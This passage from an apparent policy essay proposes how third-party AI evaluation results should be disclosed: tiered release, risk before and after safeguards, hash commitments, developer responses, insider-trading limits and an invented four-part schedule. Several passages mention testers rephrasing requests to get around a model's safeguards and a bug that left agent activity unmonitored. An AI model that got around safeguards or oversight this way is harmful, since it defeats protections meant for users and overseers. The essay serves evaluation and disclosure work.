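| Tier | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public | Research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
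| Trusted networks | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods, interpretation of results, how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

The sorting can depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has an exploitable weakness that would significantly increase biological risk, the Forum would not name the model in public. Elsewhere, however, it favors naming any public model so that outside experts can help fix the problem, so its position on models already on sale is not quite consistent. Some of the experts it consulted also want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That makes sense, because such a report contains little that anyone could misuse, and an error in it could be harmful.

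The drawback of the Forum's approach is that good results would come with full details and bad ones with very few. Readers would learn to treat a report with few details as a warning, so the secrecy would protect less than the Forum intends. An evaluator can partly avoid this by announcing before the test what it will release whatever the outcome.

The Forum also recommends stating the level of risk both before and after safeguards. The risk before safeguards shows what a model can do for someone who has stolen it, removed its safeguards or found a way around them. The risk after safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from it. A broken filter matters much more if the model is dangerous without safeguards than if it is harmless either way. Evaluators need special access to measure the risk before safeguards. For example, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards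 as well as the final version.

A developer can change a filter overnight, so a result from testing a model with safeguards needs a date and a new test after any major change. A result from testing without safeguards stays useful for longer because it describes the model itself, although better prompting may later show that the model can do more.

### How outsiders can check a delayed report

A delay gives people time to soften a report, and outsiders need a way to find out whether anyone did. An evaluation card, which is a standard record of a test and its result, could help if it included a timeline showing when the test ended, when the developer received the findings, when any agency or early customer saw them, and when the public could read them. The timeline would also record each request for more time, who made it and why, so that readers could tell whether a delay was spent on repairs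 or on arguing over wording.

The evaluator can deposit a cryptographic hash of the report to show whether the text changed, which a timeline can't do. Anthropic does this for the entries in its ledger of software flaws. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to create a different file with the same hash. The procedure has five steps.

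1. On the day testing ends, the evaluator saves the report and adds a long random number to the file.
2. The evaluator runs the file through the hash function.
3. It deposits the resulting string in a dated public register that it can't alter. The string reveals nothing about the report.
4. When the delay ends, the evaluator publishes the report together with the random number.
5. Anyone can run the published file through the same function. If the new string matches the deposited one, the text is the same as on the day of the deposit.

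The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a known sentence with a score between 0 and 100, to one decimal place, an outsider could hash all 1,001 possible versions in an instant and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file creates far too many possibilities to try.

A single hash of the whole report can't verify a redacted copy, because removing even one line changes the hash. A better method is to divide the report into parts at the start and deposit a separate hash for each, with its own random number. The public can then check each part as it comes out and count the parts still missing. If the evaluator finds a mistake, it can correct the text in a new version with its own hash and keep the old version available for comparison.

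Three precautions would make the hash more useful at almost no cost. The hash protects only what the evaluator wrote before depositing it, so the deposit should come before the developer sees a draft. If the developer has already negotiated the wording, a match means little. The register should also list every deposit, because an evaluator could otherwise deposit several versions and later reveal the most convenient one. For delays of many years, depositing hashes from two different functions would guard against researchers breaking one of them.

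### Whether companies respond to published findings

Disclosure is supposed to make developers fix their models. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that it does. The study collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

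The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They counted a company as having responded only if it had publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

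By that standard, companies had not responded to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The researchers found that governments had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

A developer that fixes a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as unresponsive, so the 86% figure does not mean that companies ignored those findings. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, for example, the company took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some agent activity unmonitored, according to Charnock and colleagues. That information comes from METR's report, so a fix like this could count as no response unless the company also wrote about it. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the study and the GovAI proposal, and both favor formal duties to respond.

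The study still gives reason not to expect too much from publication alone. It includes only published findings, so it can't show whether companies respond better or worse when a finding stays private, or whether a delay matters. It does suggest a fairly easy remedy. A release rule could require the developer's response on a set date, along with a retest, so that outsiders would not have to guess whether anything had changed.

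### Trading on undisclosed results

An embargoed result may be material non-public information for everyone who holds it. The holders include the developer's staff, the evaluators and agency officials, and can also include the developer's directors and early customers who received a warning. The White House accord adds external auditors and board committees to this group.

In the United States, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its size. Suppose a failed test has a one-in-four chance of delaying a product that accounts for 20% of a company's value. An investor who learned of the failure early might value the shares up to 5% lower and so have good reason to sell before the result becomes public.

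People who owe a duty of confidence may not trade on such information or tip off someone who will, though the law does not ban holding it. The duty can be to the company whose shares they trade or to whoever entrusted them with the information, so the law can cover an outside evaluator or a government official as well as an employee. The ban also applies to private share sales. Listed companies may not give important news to selected investors or analysts before releasing it to the public, but they can share it with others, including evaluators, who have agreed to keep it confidential.

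A company does not have to announce every important fact immediately, so an embargo on a test result is not illegal in itself. But a company may not mislead investors by telling them only part of the truth. The standard is stricter when it first sells shares to the public, because its offering document must include the facts investors need in order not to be misled. A government embargo could therefore forbid a developer to disclose a result that securities law requires it to disclose. In that case, a release rule should let the developer publish the result early, without the exploitable details.

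These questions have become urgent because many of the companies are publicly traded or soon will be. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already are. In early November, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what NDTV said could be the largest share offering ever. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress appeared at the same time, and METR's staff had more detailed estimates than they could publish. Nobody has suggested that anyone misused those estimates, but investors would have liked to see them.

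Evaluators and agencies can borrow the usual precautions against insider trading from finance. They can bar people who see results from trading in the developer, its main rivals and its large shareholders. The timeline on an evaluation card can also serve as the list of people under that ban. Agencies and evaluators can publish outside trading hours and give everyone the result at once, as the Federal Reserve does with stress tests. A shorter embargo also reduces the risk, because fewer people see the results early and each has less time to be tempted to trade.

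### One report with four clocks

The following schedule is an illustration. Its dates, results and time limits are invented, and no agency uses it.

Suppose a government body tests a new model that will run on its developer's computers. The planned testing ends on March 1. Without safeguards, the model completes 24 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network. With safeguards, it completes three, but the testers find a way to phrase requests that gets around most of the protection. They divide their report into four parts.

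| Part | Clock starts | Publication date | If nobody acts | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding, before and after safeguards | End date in the test plan | Launch day, or day 30 if the model has not launched | Testers publish | None |
| Scores and margins of error | End date in the test plan | With the headline, but no earlier than day 14 | Testers publish | Once, for seven days, to correct a specific error |
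| Methods | Publication of the headline | 30 days later | Testers publish | Once, for 30 days, if an independent reviewer agrees that a passage reveals the developer's own technique |
| Exploitable details | The day the testers have warned every affected developer | When a retest confirms the repair, or after 30 days | Testers publish | 30 days at a time, if the reviewer gives a public reason |

Test questions, and anything that could help someone cause mass casualties, would have no deadline for release. The testers would announce that they are withholding such material and deposit a cryptographic hash of it.

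The developer launches the model on March 11, and the headline comes out that day. The scores follow on March 15. The testers warned the affected developers on March 3, so the details of the weakness are due by April 2. The developer's first repair blocks the exact phrasing the testers used, but a paraphrase still works. A second repair passes the retest on March 30, and the testers publish the details that day. The methods come out on April 10.

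If results lose value at the rate in Vercel's data, buyers lose none of the headline's value, about 6% of the scores' value and 27% of the details' value. They lose 39% of the methods' value, but researchers are the main readers of the methods, and their interest fades more slowly. If one embargo had covered the whole report until April 10, buyers would have lost 39% of the headline's value too.

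### Where the schedule could fail

A developer would look for ways to delay publication. It can't claim that testing is still going on, because the test plan fixed the end date in advance, and it can't avoid publication by never launching the model. It might label much of the report as exploitable, so the testers decide which findings are exploitable, and a reviewer outside the company hears any appeal. It is harder to stop a developer from launching a slightly different version under a new name. The old report could apply to the new version until a retest shows a difference, but the developer could fairly complain if the testers took months to retest it.

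Testers may also write a headline milder than the results justify if they depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Publishing the scores and methods soon afterward makes this riskier, because any reader can compare them with the headline.

The schedule would take a lot of work. If six developers each released a frontier model every 49 days, the testers would have about 45 reports a year and, with four parts per report, 180 publication dates. The FDA struggled to redact far simpler documents, and a missed date would quietly extend the embargo. Writing the four parts separately from the start avoids most redaction, and a website can publish each finished file automatically unless the reviewer stops it. A small agency might still do better to publish the headline and scores together, so that it has only three dates per report to meet.

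Security is the most serious objection. In the example, attackers can learn from the headline on March 11 that the safeguards have a weakness, 19 days before it is repaired. Even if the testers leave out the subject and the phrasing, knowing that a way around the safeguards exists may encourage people to look for it. But customers need the same information to add their own protections. If even a vague headline would be dangerous, the developer should probably repair the safeguards before launching the model, although testers in a voluntary program can't require this.

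A report published quickly can also become misleading. By March 30, the headline about the model's safeguards is out of date and unfair to the developer. In June, somebody may find a new way around the safeguards, making a report that mentions a successful repair too favorable. Each headline therefore needs a date and a model version, and the testers need to add a public note within days of learning that a finding no longer holds. This commits them to monitoring the model after the final disclosure deadline, which the budget for a single test may not cover.
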